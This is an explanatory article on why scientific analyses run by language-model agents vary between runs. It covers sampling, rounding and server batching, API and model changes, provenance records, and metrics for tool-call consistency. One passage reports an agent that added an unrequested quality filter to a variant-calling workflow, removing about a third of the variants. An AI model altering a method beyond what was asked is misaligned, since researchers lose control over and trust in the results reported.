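# Reliability of scientific workflows run by language models: nondeterminism, provenance and the limits of conversational control

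## What happens when a language model runs a scientific analysis

A scientific workflow is a series of computational steps that turns data into a result, such as loading measurements, cleaning them, fitting a curve and drawing a plot. Scientists have long built workflows by hand, as scripts or as a series of clicks in a program. Increasingly, they describe the analysis in plain language to a large language model, a program that is trained on text and generates its answers piece by piece, and let the model work out the steps. This saves a great deal of time, but the model can use a different method when it is given the same request again and return a different number, and its answer may not show that the method changed.

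A small request from semiconductor physics shows where the choices sit. A photoluminescence spectrum records, wavelength by wavelength, the light that a material gives off after a laser has excited it. The spectrum usually has a peak. A researcher measures it at a series of laser powers and wants to know how the brightness of the peak, $I$, grows with the power, $P$. The standard description is a power law:

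$$I = aP^b, \qquad \log I = \log a + b \log P$$

On logarithmic axes this relationship is a straight line with slope $b$, and doubling the power multiplies the brightness by $2^b$. Physicists use the exponent as a clue to how the material absorbs and emits light. It typically lies between 1 and 2, according to *Colour Centre Formation in Silicon-On-Insulator for On-Chip Photonic Integration* (2026). An exponent of 2 corresponds to absorbing two photons at once.

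*It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool* (Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to "fit the peak at each power and report how its intensity depends on power". This leaves almost every choice open, including which curve should describe the peak, what range of wavelengths to fit, whether "intensity" means the peak's height or the area under it, and whether one power law covers all the data. A doctoral student in Crete who worked with the researchers had settled these questions over four years but hadn't written down any of the answers. She fitted a Voigt curve (a blend of a bell curve and the sharper Lorentzian), let the wavelength window follow the peak as it moved, took the raw height, and used two power laws that split near 10 microwatts, where the signal starts to saturate.

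The split can matter a lot. For one tellurium device, *Gate-Tunable Mid-Infrared Electroluminescence from Te/MoS2 p-n Heterojunctions* (2026) reports an exponent of 1.9 at low power and 1.1 at high power. A single line through all those points would have a slope between the two and describe neither regime. The physicists also measured area and kept the same window at every power, while the Crete student measured height and changed the window, though neither practice is wrong.

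### Three ways to run the request

In the oldest arrangement, a person operates the software. The student opens the file for each of twenty-odd power levels, applies the same sequence of operations, and copies the results into one notebook. This is slow and she can make mistakes, but her habits keep the method the same from file to file.

In the second arrangement, the researcher uploads the data and types the request, the model writes a short program, a computer runs it, and the model describes the output. The model chooses the curve, the window and the other settings, even if the researcher never thought about them. If the researcher asks again, the model writes a new program. Often the model works as an agent, which means it repeatedly requests a computation, reads the result and decides what to do next. If the first fit fails, an agent may switch to another curve, so the final method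 also depends on the results of earlier steps.

The third arrangement uses programs that somebody has already written and tested. A tool is a function that software makes available to the model. To use it, the model issues a tool call, a structured request that names the function and supplies its arguments. *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly* (Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues, 2026) includes a tool call for designing an alloy, which names a stored workflow, a dataset, two target properties, limits on chromium and cobalt, and the number of candidates wanted. A schema defines a tool's inputs and outputs in machine-readable form, so a program can reject a call that puts a word where a number belongs.

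The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, defines how a model discovers tools, reads their schemas and calls them. *From Query to Plot* (Watts, 2026) describes a system that uses MCP for ATLAS, one of the large particle detectors at CERN. Its tools look up datasets, fetch auxiliary data and run the analysis software that ATLAS physicists already use.

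A typed tool has a strict schema and runs the same fixed procedure whenever a model calls it. If the student's routine is inside a typed tool, the model cannot swap her Voigt curve for something else, but it still decides which tool to call and how to fill in any argument the schema leaves open. MCP does not help with those decisions, because it covers finding and invoking tools but not translating a research question into a structured request (Balis, Orzechowski and colleagues, *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow*, 2026).

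### What workflow managers already guarantee

Before language models existed, scientists had a good way to keep their methods from drifting. They used workflow managers, which are programs that run an analysis from an explicit specification. The specification is usually a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which each node is a step and each arrow means that one step needs the output of another. "Acyclic" means that no path of arrows leads back to its start, so the manager can always find an order in which to run the steps. In the spectrum analysis, each of the twenty-odd peak fits depends on a data file, and the power-law fit depends on all the peak fits.

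In Snakemake, the user writes rules for making output files from input files, then asks for the final file. Snakemake works backwards from that file, looking for a rule that can make each missing input, until it has the whole graph of steps. *Sustainable data analysis with Snakemake* (Mölder, Jablonski and colleagues, 2025) describes how Snakemake also installs the exact software versions each step requires. Snakemake can generate tests that rerun a step and compare the output, byte by byte, with a result that someone has checked.

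*Software engineering for reproducible pipeline development in bioinformatics* explains that Nextflow runs each task in its own directory and identifies it by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the task's inputs and code. Nextflow also traces execution automatically and can resume an interrupted run. *Complete Data Analysis Workflow for Quantitative DIA Mass Spectrometry Using Nextflow* lists both features among the reasons for choosing it.

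Galaxy does similar work through a web browser. *Galaxy for accessible, reproducible, and collaborative data analyses* (Afgan, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 650,000 registered users and about two million jobs a month on the main public servers. Galaxy automatically keeps a history of inputs, parameters and outputs. *Guidance framework to apply best practices in ecological data analysis* contrasts this with hand-written code, where the analyst must keep track of the settings at every run.

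Workflow managers provide strong guarantees that the stated steps ran in a valid order, with the stated settings and software, and that a record exists. They don't guarantee that the steps made scientific sense, which is why Mölder and colleagues separate technical from methodological validity. They also don't write the specification. Balis and colleagues consider running a workflow a largely solved problem, but specifying one is still manual or semi-automated work that requires knowledge of both the science and the computing. Strickland and colleagues similarly complain that users must learn the abstractions and edit files every time they want to try something. Language models are attractive because they take over this work, but they also introduce variation into the specification, since the same prompt may produce different DAGs on different occasions.

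### When a model replaces the transition rule

Shin, Souza and colleagues (2025), in *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era*, give a compact way to see what changes. They treat a conventional workflow as a finite state machine:

$$M = (S, \Sigma, \delta, s_0, F), \qquad \delta : S \times \Sigma \to S$$

Here $S$ is the set of stages, $\Sigma$ the events and data that can arrive, $s_0$ the starting stage and $F$ the set of final stages. The transition rule $\delta$ maps the current stage and the latest event or data to the next stage. When a peak fit finishes, for instance, $\delta$ sends the machine to the next power level. Somebody fixed $\delta$ before the run, so the same inputs always produce the same sequence of stages. Shin and colleagues attribute both the reproducibility and the rigidity of ordinary workflows to this.

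They then loosen the rule by degrees. An adaptive workflow adds observations, $\delta : S \times \Sigma \times O \to S$, so that a poor fit can trigger a second attempt with a wider window, though a person still wrote that branch in advance. A learning workflow updates the rule from its history $H$, so that $\delta_{t+1} = L(\delta_t, H)$. An optimising one searches for the rule that minimises some cost $J$. At the far end stands

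$$M' = \Omega(M, C, G)$$

where $\Omega$ rewrites the machine itself, stages included, in light of the context $C$ and of goals $G$ that may also change. Shin and colleagues place agents built on language models here. A model that writes fresh fitting code does the job of $\Omega$, because no list of stages exists for anyone to inspect until it has answered. A model that picks from a catalogue of fixed tools does something milder. The stages exist beforehand, and the model chooses a path among them.

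By their account, verification is tractable for a fixed $\delta$ but undecidable for $\Omega$, meaning that no general procedure can determine in advance how every machine $\Omega$ might produce will behave. They also suggest that reproducing such a workflow may come to mean replicating the conditions and logic of its decisions instead of its outputs, which would be hard for a reader who only wants to check an exponent.

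Their notation, if anything, makes the model look more predictable than it is, because a function $\Omega$ returns the same $M'$ whenever $M$, $C$ and $G$ are the same. A language model in ordinary use samples its text from a probability distribution, so $M' \sim p(M' \mid M, C, G)$ would be more accurate. Even with the same context, different runs can produce different machines.

### Four things "reproducible" can mean

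*Reproducibility vs. Replicability* (Plesser, 2018) describes how "reproducibility" came to have conflicting definitions. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout used "reproducing" to mean running the same software on the same data. The Association for Computing Machinery later used "reproducibility" to mean that an independent group builds everything afresh, which is replication in Claerbout's terms. To describe what is lost when a language model runs an analysis, it is more useful to ask which of four things stayed the same than to rely on that single word.

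| What stays the same | How to test it on the spectrum |
|---|---|
| The bytes | The output files of two runs match bit for bit |
| The numbers, within a tolerance | The two values of $b$ differ by less than an agreed amount |
| The method | Both runs used the same curve, window, measure of intensity and split |
| The conclusion | Both runs support the same claim, such as "brightness grows in proportion to power" |

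The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, steps, code and conditions. The National Academies consider it reasonable to expect bitwise identical results from most computations, but they accept a range of results where, for example, parallel processors introduce small rounding differences. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, places both standards on a six-level scale. Level 3 compares files by their hashes, and level 5 checks whether a fresh analysis with a different AI agent falls within tolerances that the original researcher published. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) adds a check on conclusions, rating each original claim as supported, partially supported or not supported by the reproduced results.

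A run that passes one test may still fail another. Matching bytes guarantee matching numbers, but matching numbers do not show that the method stayed the same, because a Lorentzian and a Voigt fit can agree on $b$ when the data are clean. An unchanged method can produce different bytes because the output file contains the date. A conclusion may hold even when the method changes, or it may flip because a small change in $b$ takes it over a threshold.

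A reproducible result can still be wrong. The National Academies note that if the source code contains a mistake, a second researcher who runs it will get the same incorrect result. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes the same point about laboratory robots, which can repeat a systematic error with great precision. At the top level of the scale Barnes proposes, independent researchers have publicly confirmed that they regenerated the result, but the observations could still be corrupt, or everyone's code could contain the same bug. A typed tool that always fits the wrong peak would pass all four tests in the table.

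### Replay and regeneration

Replay means rerunning the code, tool calls or workflow saved from an earlier run. The model takes no part in choosing the analysis. With the same data, code, settings and software environment, the program should do what it did before. However, *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* warns that the same code can give different results in a different environment, and that the "same" data source may have changed since. Laboratory software may also open only on the workstation that holds the licence. These are old problems, and containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, deal with many of them.

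Regeneration means asking the model again, which then chooses the analysis afresh. Saving the prompt does not guarantee the same result, because the prompt did not specify the curve or the window, and the model may choose them differently each time. The company that serves the model may also have replaced it with another version.

A scientist may well need both replay and regeneration. Replay shows whether the published exponent came from the published computation. It also lets the student treat next month's sample exactly as she treated this one, so that a difference in $b$ reflects the samples. Replay cannot show whether the finding depends on one arbitrary choice, but regeneration gives some evidence about that. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) recommends repeating runs and reporting the variability, to distinguish claims that hold across runs from claims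 that depend on a particular output.

Repeated runs of one model are a fairly weak test, though, since they may share a bad habit. Barnes asks for more at level 5: the researcher works with a different agent and builds a new pipeline from the published account, without simply feeding it the old prompts. (Barnes also uses "replayable" more broadly, for a project that publishes its agent instructions and full transcripts.)

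### The record, and who decides what runs

Provenance is the record of which data, code, settings, people and models produced a result. For a conventional workflow, *Design considerations for workflow management systems use in production genomics research* lists the sequence of steps, the actual commands, the parameters and the handling of the data. An agent's work requires more records, and *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* calls for prompts, outputs, timestamps, configurations and model versions, plus access dates when the model is accessed through a company's interface. A trace is the ordered record of an agent's tool calls, arguments and outputs in one run.

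Auditability also requires that someone who was not there can use the record to establish what ran and who decided it. Even a complete folder of chat logs is not auditable if nobody can connect a line of conversation to a number in the paper. A trace can also show that the model fitted a Lorentzian without showing why, and asking the model for its reasons produces newly generated text rather than a record of the original decision.

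The harder question is who decides what runs. Strickland and colleagues distinguish two kinds of authority. Conversational authority is the power to interpret a request, ask questions and propose an action. Execution authority is the power to determine which computation runs. To find out who holds execution authority, they look for the last machine-readable specification that the computer accepts for execution.

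A student who operates her own software controls both the discussion of the analysis and what runs. When a model writes the code, the model controls both, and any vagueness in the request carries over into the computation. With a workflow manager, a written specification determines what runs, but there is little conversation. Typed tools and schema checks aim to separate the two, so that the model can talk freely while code that somebody fixed beforehand determines what runs.

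The division can exist in name only. If the model has a "run Python" tool whose schema accepts any string of code, every call will pass the schema check and the model will still decide as much as it did before.

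## Why the same prompt can produce different text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, the logit $z_i$, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary. Software then turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the probabilities favour the top-scoring tokens. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats this for the next token. This process, called sampling, is the variation that developers put in on purpose. The draws come from a random number generator, so fixing its seed (starting value) repeats them, but only if the probabilities also stay the same.

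Suppose a model is about to name a curve for the photoluminescence peak. "Voigt" has a logit of 10.00, "Lorentzian" has 9.99, and every other option has a much lower logit.

| Temperature | Voigt | Lorentzian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and takes the token with the largest logit. This is called greedy decoding, and researchers often choose it because they expect the same text every time. It removes the random draw, but the logits for "Voigt" and "Lorentzian" are still only 0.01 apart, and that small difference now determines the choice. If some disturbance lowered the "Voigt" logit by 0.02, the probabilities at temperature 1 would move by half a percentage point, while greedy decoding would switch from always choosing "Voigt" to always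 choosing "Lorentzian".

### Rounding and the order of addition

Such disturbances come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, about 16 in the usual format for scientific work, so the order of an addition can change its result:

$$(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 1 = 1, \qquad 10^{20} + (-10^{20} + 1) = 0$$

In the second sum, the computer first adds 1 to $-10^{20}$. It would need 20 digits to hold the exact answer, so it rounds the answer back to $-10^{20}$ and the 1 disappears.

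Language models mostly use much coarser numbers. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first makes 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If each is added to 1 in turn, both are rounded away and the total is 1. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same total.

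A logit is the result of an enormous number of such additions. Yuan and colleagues examined the point where two greedy answers to the same question diverged. In one run "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The first run's lead of about six points corresponds to a logit gap of only 0.125 (since $e^{0.125} \approx 1.133$), which is a single BF16 step for numbers between 16 and 32. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) report a change of exactly this size at the 280th step of an answer, where a logit moved from 24.625 to 24.5 and two competing tokens swapped ranks.

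A difference in one token affects the text that follows, because the model generates each token based on the ones before it. After writing "Lorentzian", for example, it goes on to write code for a Lorentzian fit.

### The other users on the server

Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions between runs to thread scheduling. A graphics processor (GPU) does many calculations in parallel, and they may finish in a different order each time. Horace He, in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), argues that this is mostly the wrong explanation. When he multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times, he got the same bits every time.

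His own explanation is server load. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch because this is much more efficient. The GPU's arithmetic routines, called kernels, adapt to the batch size. When there are many requests, each GPU core can add up one row of numbers from start to finish. When there are few, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum into pieces, gives them to different cores and combines the subtotals. This changes the order of addition, and hence the rounding. No information leaks between users, but someone who sends the same prompt twice can't see or control who else is using the server.

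He tested this by requesting 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large Qwen model at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

A long, open-ended biography can vary at many points, so the 80 versions probably don't indicate how often a short command would vary. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33 of 1,319 answers to school mathematics problems changed when only the load on the server changed. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that required a function call, and two of them, about 1%, produced a different call when the batch changed. If each of 50 calls had an independent 1% chance of changing, the chance that at least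 one changed would be about 40%.

The same request can produce different text even without batching it with others, as Qi and colleagues found in repeated runs on one type of GPU. The cause was the default software for attention, the operation by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. When they turned that software off, the runs matched.

### What it costs to remove the variation

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* addresses this with batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman completions were identical, but inference was slower. Serving 1,000 requests with a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the new kernels, and 42 seconds with the new kernels and an improved attention kernel.

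Researchers who run open models on their own machines can now choose deterministic inference in vLLM and SGLang, the usual software for serving them. vLLM has a batch-invariant mode, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang that builds on the Thinking Machines work. These modes can be much slower. Xin and colleagues measured 1.59 to 6.34 times the normal time per token in SGLang's mode and 2.83 to 10.3 times in vLLM's. *LLM-42* (2026) also reports that one request that needs determinism forces its whole batch through the slow kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in the example given. It suggests this may be why people use the deterministic modes mainly for debugging and verification.

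Faster methods exist, though so far they come from research prototypes. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the ordinary fast kernels and pads the work to fixed shapes, which gave 15–324% more throughput than batch-invariant inference. Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, fixes only the few batch-dependent values that the engine uses to pick a kernel. After tuning for the expected traffic, its time per token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal. If these results carry over to ordinary servers, speed will no longer be much of a reason to accept nondeterministic inference.

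A setting labelled "deterministic" may not work for every model, so it needs checking on the one in use. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the batch, how the server split a long prompt, and its reuse of stored calculations. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations of the vLLM and SGLang modes failed some comparisons in every category, and vLLM's mode failed all 90 that involved splitting the prompt differently. The test required every bit of every logit to match, and many mismatches at that level would never change a word of the output. Qin and colleagues then built their own engine with machine-checked proofs of determinism, and it passed all 5,488 comparisons.

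The other approach is to use higher-precision numbers, so that rounding rarely matters. Yuan and colleagues ran models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For a DeepSeek reasoning model on a set of mathematics problems, over 90% of the answers diverged at some point in BF16 (a 16-bit format), compared with 2.2% in FP32 (32-bit). On a 30-problem competition set, the standard deviation of the model's accuracy across the 12 set-ups was about 9 percentage points (nearly three problems) in BF16 and zero in FP32.

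FP32 doubles memory and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore also tried storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32, which needed 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%. This makes flips rare but doesn't rule them out. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a method that narrows the gap between number formats for less than 4% extra delay, but it doesn't guarantee identical output either.

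This problem also affects scientific models that contain a language model. *Determinism analysis in Hybrid-LLM-GNN modeling for materials property prediction* (Li, Wines and colleagues, 2026) examined a system that predicts the properties of materials and found that differences in hardware and software caused its predictions to differ, both across whole datasets and for individual samples.

### What commercial services offer

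Most scientists use the strongest models through a company's programming interface (API), where they can't choose the kernels or the number format. In 2026 they are losing the temperature setting as well. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature as removed from the API version of 21 October 2026, along with top_p and top_k, which restrict sampling to the likelier tokens. A request that includes any of the three gets an error. GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom values for temperature or top_p either, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. It also doesn't return token probabilities, so users can't see how close a tie between tokens was.

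Some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it without returning an error. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, warns in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that this happens to temperatures sent to that model through its service. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking an economics exam, set the temperature to zero on every call but found that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's R1 ignore the setting. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.5 from ten models and acknowledges that three of them may have used a different one, because the gateway doesn't report the temperature applied. A methods section that says "temperature 0" may therefore correctly report the temperature requested but not the one the model used.

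Setting a seed does not guarantee identical output. OpenAI's guide to the seed setting describes outputs as "mostly deterministic" and tells users to check the system fingerprint, a code that identifies the current combination of model weights and infrastructure. Microsoft, which sells access to the same kind of interface, says that responses can still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint match. This variation would be expected if batching is the cause, since neither the seed nor the fingerprint controls which other requests the server is processing.

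*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) defines a model's background temperature as the effective randomness that remains when the nominal temperature is zero. This is useful because researchers can measure the randomness without knowing what the company's servers are doing.

### When the model itself changes

The model itself also usually changes over a period of months. Many API names are aliases that point to whichever version the company currently prefers. OpenAI updated the model behind its "chat-latest" alias four times between late June and late November 2026. A script that uses the alias can therefore send its questions to four successive models without being edited.

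Using the same model name doesn't always guarantee the same behavior. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, without renaming either model, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. An agent using either model to judge the quality of a fit from a plot could have reached different verdicts before and after the fix.

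The text that reaches the model can also change even when the researcher types the same prompt. Companies may place their own instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's text, and the user often can't see them. In long agent sessions, software also compacts the history by replacing old material with something shorter. OpenAI's agent service began doing this in the background by default on 30 October 2026. If the model can search the web, the results will differ from one month to the next. The company may also change where the model searches. For example, OpenAI's healthcare configurations search a dedicated index of medical sources.

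Old model versions eventually become unavailable. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, after which requests to that model fail. On 30 September 2026, it told developers that Claude Sonnet 4.5, then about a year old, would retire on 30 November. Many papers spend longer than two months in peer review. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again, but researchers can't rely on this when planning a replication. The psychophysics study lost one of its models before its main data collection began.

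### Rerunning published studies

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) studied how much of this matters in practice. They examined 85 articles that ran experiments with language models, all from two leading software engineering conferences of 2024. Eighteen used OpenAI models and came with code and data that looked usable, but only five of those were complete enough to run. The researchers ran each one up to 30 times, or until they had spent $500. None was fully reproducible, and only two of the five were partly reproducible.

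The misses were sometimes large. One article had reported that GPT-4 successfully translated 79.9% of Python programs into other languages. Fifteen new runs gave a 95% interval of 45.6% to 55.3%, a gap that run-to-run variation can't explain. The article hadn't specified the exact version of GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one. Another article had proposed adding information about a program's meaning to the prompt to improve code summaries. On the version of GPT-3.5 that was still available, the method did slightly better than the baseline for Java but worse for Python and PHP, reversing the original finding for those two languages.

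Not all of this is due to language models. Of the 85 articles, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to recover. Missing files and unspecified software versions would make any computational study impossible to reproduce. The only obstacle Angermeir and colleagues identify as specific to commercial models is that companies withdraw them, which affected five of the 18 studies. Reporting on the models was still incomplete. Only 29 of the 85 articles gave the temperature, and eight did not identify the model used.

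In *Randomness In Large Language Models* (July 2026), the economists Coqueret, Llull and colleagues give guidance to researchers who use models to produce data, for instance by classifying documents. They trace variation in output to deliberate sampling, unannounced model updates, rounding and expert routing (many large models send each token through only some of their parts, called experts). Setting the temperature to zero removes, at most, the variation from sampling. They conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible through a company's API, and that running an open model locally gives more control, though reproduction still depends on the complete hardware and software stack. They propose a reporting standard for articles and replication packages, and mainly advise treating an output as one draw from a distribution rather than as a fixed measurement.

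This makes a single run a sample of one. Yuan and colleagues recommend doing several runs and reporting the mean accuracy, average answer length and error bars, or using FP32 for a single greedy run. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of models' statements about themselves, is a good example of record-keeping. It lists each model's exact provider string, reasoning settings and query dates. It also publishes the saved measurements, so anyone can regenerate the numbers and figures without calling a model, and it treats those measurements as the reference because the deployed models will change.

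### The same answer to the same input

A laboratory that runs an open model on its own hardware, keeps the weights and uses an engine with proven determinism may still get different results when it rewords a prompt. The definition of determinism that Qin and colleagues use requires matching output only when two requests have the same prompt and initial sampler state, on the same model and configuration. If "fit the peak" leads to a Voigt curve, "please fit the peak" may lead to a Lorentzian one, and the engine will reproduce each result under the same conditions.

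Everything an agent reads becomes part of the prompt for its next step, so its input keeps changing. A tool that prints the time or the name of a temporary folder gives the model a new input even if the data are the same, and so does an earlier question in the same conversation. Determinism can hide how sensitive the output is to such changes. A researcher who sees ten identical answers may take them as evidence that the method is stable, when the model has only produced the same one of several almost equally likely outputs each time.

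In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) ask which differences in output affect later processing, and consider identical output the wrong requirement. Two programs with different variable names can fit the same curve in the same window and return the same exponent, but one changed token in a tool call can send the data to a different routine.

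## How repeated runs differ in the tools and arguments chosen

A tool call leaves a more useful record than prose does, because anyone can compare two traces call by call. Suppose a researcher gives an agent the photoluminescence request twice and gets these two invented traces:

| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `load_spectra(folder="powers")` | `load_spectra(folder="powers")` |
| 2 | `subtract_background(method="linear")` | `fit_peak(curve="Voigt", window_nm=60)` |
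| 3 | `fit_peak(curve="Voigt", window_nm=40)` | `fit_power_law(intensity="height", split_uW=10)` |
| 4 | `fit_power_law(intensity="height", split_uW=10)` | |

Run B skips the background subtraction and fits over a wider window. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines one score for each kind of difference.

Tool sequence similarity (TSS) looks only at the names of the tools. It uses the edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of names into the other. Here the distance is 1, because deleting "subtract_background" from Run A gives the list for Run B. Dividing by the length of the longer list and subtracting from one gives

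$$\text{TSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(s_A, s_B)}{\max(|s_A|, |s_B|)} = 1 - \frac{1}{4} = 0.75$$

Argument consistency (AC) compares the settings, written as key-value pairs such as curve = "Voigt". For each step that both runs reach, it divides the number of pairs the two calls share by the number of distinct pairs in the two calls together, then averages over the steps:

$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|f(A_i) \cap f(B_i)|}{|f(A_i) \cup f(B_i)|} = \frac{1 + 0 + 0}{3} \approx 0.33$$

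With more than two runs, both scores average over all the pairs of runs.

The two zeros occur because the missing step moves the rest of Run B up one place, so the formula compares a background subtraction with a peak fit. Matching the calls by tool name instead gives a very different average of 0.78, because the loading and power-law calls agree completely and the peak fits share one pair out of three. Yagubyan acknowledges that AC mixes differences in arguments with differences in tools, so a low AC doesn't necessarily mean that the settings varied.

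The scores also don't reflect how much a step matters. Skipping the background subtraction lowers TSS by 0.25, and so would skipping a step that only draws a plot. An agent with a single tool that runs Python code would get a TSS of 1 whenever it called the tool the same number of times, whatever code it wrote.

### An experiment with office tasks

Yagubyan, an independent researcher, applied these scores to 19 office tasks, such as emailing a contact, finding a free hour in a calendar or adding up the value of some stock. The agents had 10 simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input, so the tools added no variation. Six models attempted every task ten times at temperature 1, which produced 1,140 traces. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, all old by late 2026.

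TSS averaged 0.87 and AC averaged 0.69. The agents usually called the same tools in the same order but filled in the arguments differently. Their final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time. GPT-4.1-mini had the highest TSS (0.92) and Llama had the lowest (0.71). The differences between models in AC were not statistically significant.

Four of the tasks were deliberately vague, for example "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." On these, AC was 0.52, compared with 0.72 on the other tasks, and TSS was 0.79, compared with 0.89. Yagubyan concludes that clarifying a request does more for consistency than switching to another model. This is plausible, but the experiment included only four vague tasks and didn't compare vague and clear versions of the same request.

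When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. Yagubyan therefore suggests monitoring the first two calls. But even the hard tasks took only three calls on average, so most runs had few later steps at which to diverge. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B diverged by the second step on about half of the questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did so on only 4–6%. A check on the first two calls would miss most of the divergence in those newer models.

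Yagubyan also scored each trace for correctness, and 77.1% were correct. Among combinations of model and task with a TSS of at least 0.90, 90.2% of traces were correct, compared with 61.2% for the rest. AC did not correlate significantly with correctness ($r = 0.12$), and Yagubyan therefore calls variation in arguments "benign".

### When a changed argument changes the method

This may often be true for office work. A search for "alice" finds the same contact as a search for "Alice", and two polite emails can say the same thing in different words. But the experiment is weak evidence even for office work, partly because of its scoring. A trace counted as correct if it called all the required tools, its key arguments matched certain patterns and its final answer addressed the request. One email task checked that the message went to Alice and mentioned 3pm, so the scoring treated any other difference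 in the message as harmless. Leaving out a required tool, however, made a trace incorrect by definition and usually lowered TSS too, so some of the link between TSS and correctness comes from the scoring rules.

The statistics don't rule out an effect of arguments either. The reported correlation and its p-value of 0.31 imply about 75 data points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.11 to 0.34. That interval includes 0.32, the correlation between TSS and correctness.

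Many tool arguments in a scientific analysis are part of its method. Writing a date as 2026-03-02 or 2 March 2026 makes no difference if the tool reads both correctly. However, widening the fit window from 40 to 60 nanometres can bring a second peak into the fit, and changing a quality threshold changes which data are included. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) examines how such variation affects statistical conclusions.

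The software's design also affects whether a choice appears as a tool or an argument. One server might offer two tools, "fit_voigt" and "fit_lorentzian", while another offers a single "fit_peak" tool with a "curve" argument. Switching curves between runs would lower TSS on the first server but only AC on the second. A general rule that tool differences matter and argument differences do not would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

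In *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows*, Sochat and Milroy (2026) asked an agent based on a Google Gemini model 21 times to build and run a variant-calling workflow, which finds the places where a sample's DNA differs from a reference genome. The agent's workflows had between 3 and 11 steps and followed seven different sequences of operations. Nineteen runs produced a usable result, and 18 of those found exactly the same variants as a workflow the researchers had written by hand, so most of the variation in structure was harmless.

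The remaining run added an unrequested quality filter. The filter removed 230 variants, about a third of those in the reference result, although the unfiltered output had matched the reference perfectly. The agent added the filter as a separate step, so it would count as one insertion in TSS. If the variant-calling tool had offered a minimum-quality argument, the agent could have applied the same filter by setting it, and the sequence of tools would not have changed.

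A laboratory comparing traces could list the arguments that define its method, such as the window, the curve and the threshold, and require those to match exactly. It could convert dates and file paths to a standard form before comparing them, and ignore the wording of notes. This takes some expert work for each tool, but it would give a much more meaningful score than counting every argument equally.

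### Newer models and scientific agents

Newer models still vary from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on customer-service tasks and on general tasks involving web browsing and files. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. Their measure of order is the same as TSS, and a second measure compares how often each type of action occurs. Agents scored substantially higher on the second measure, so they chose similar actions but in different orders.

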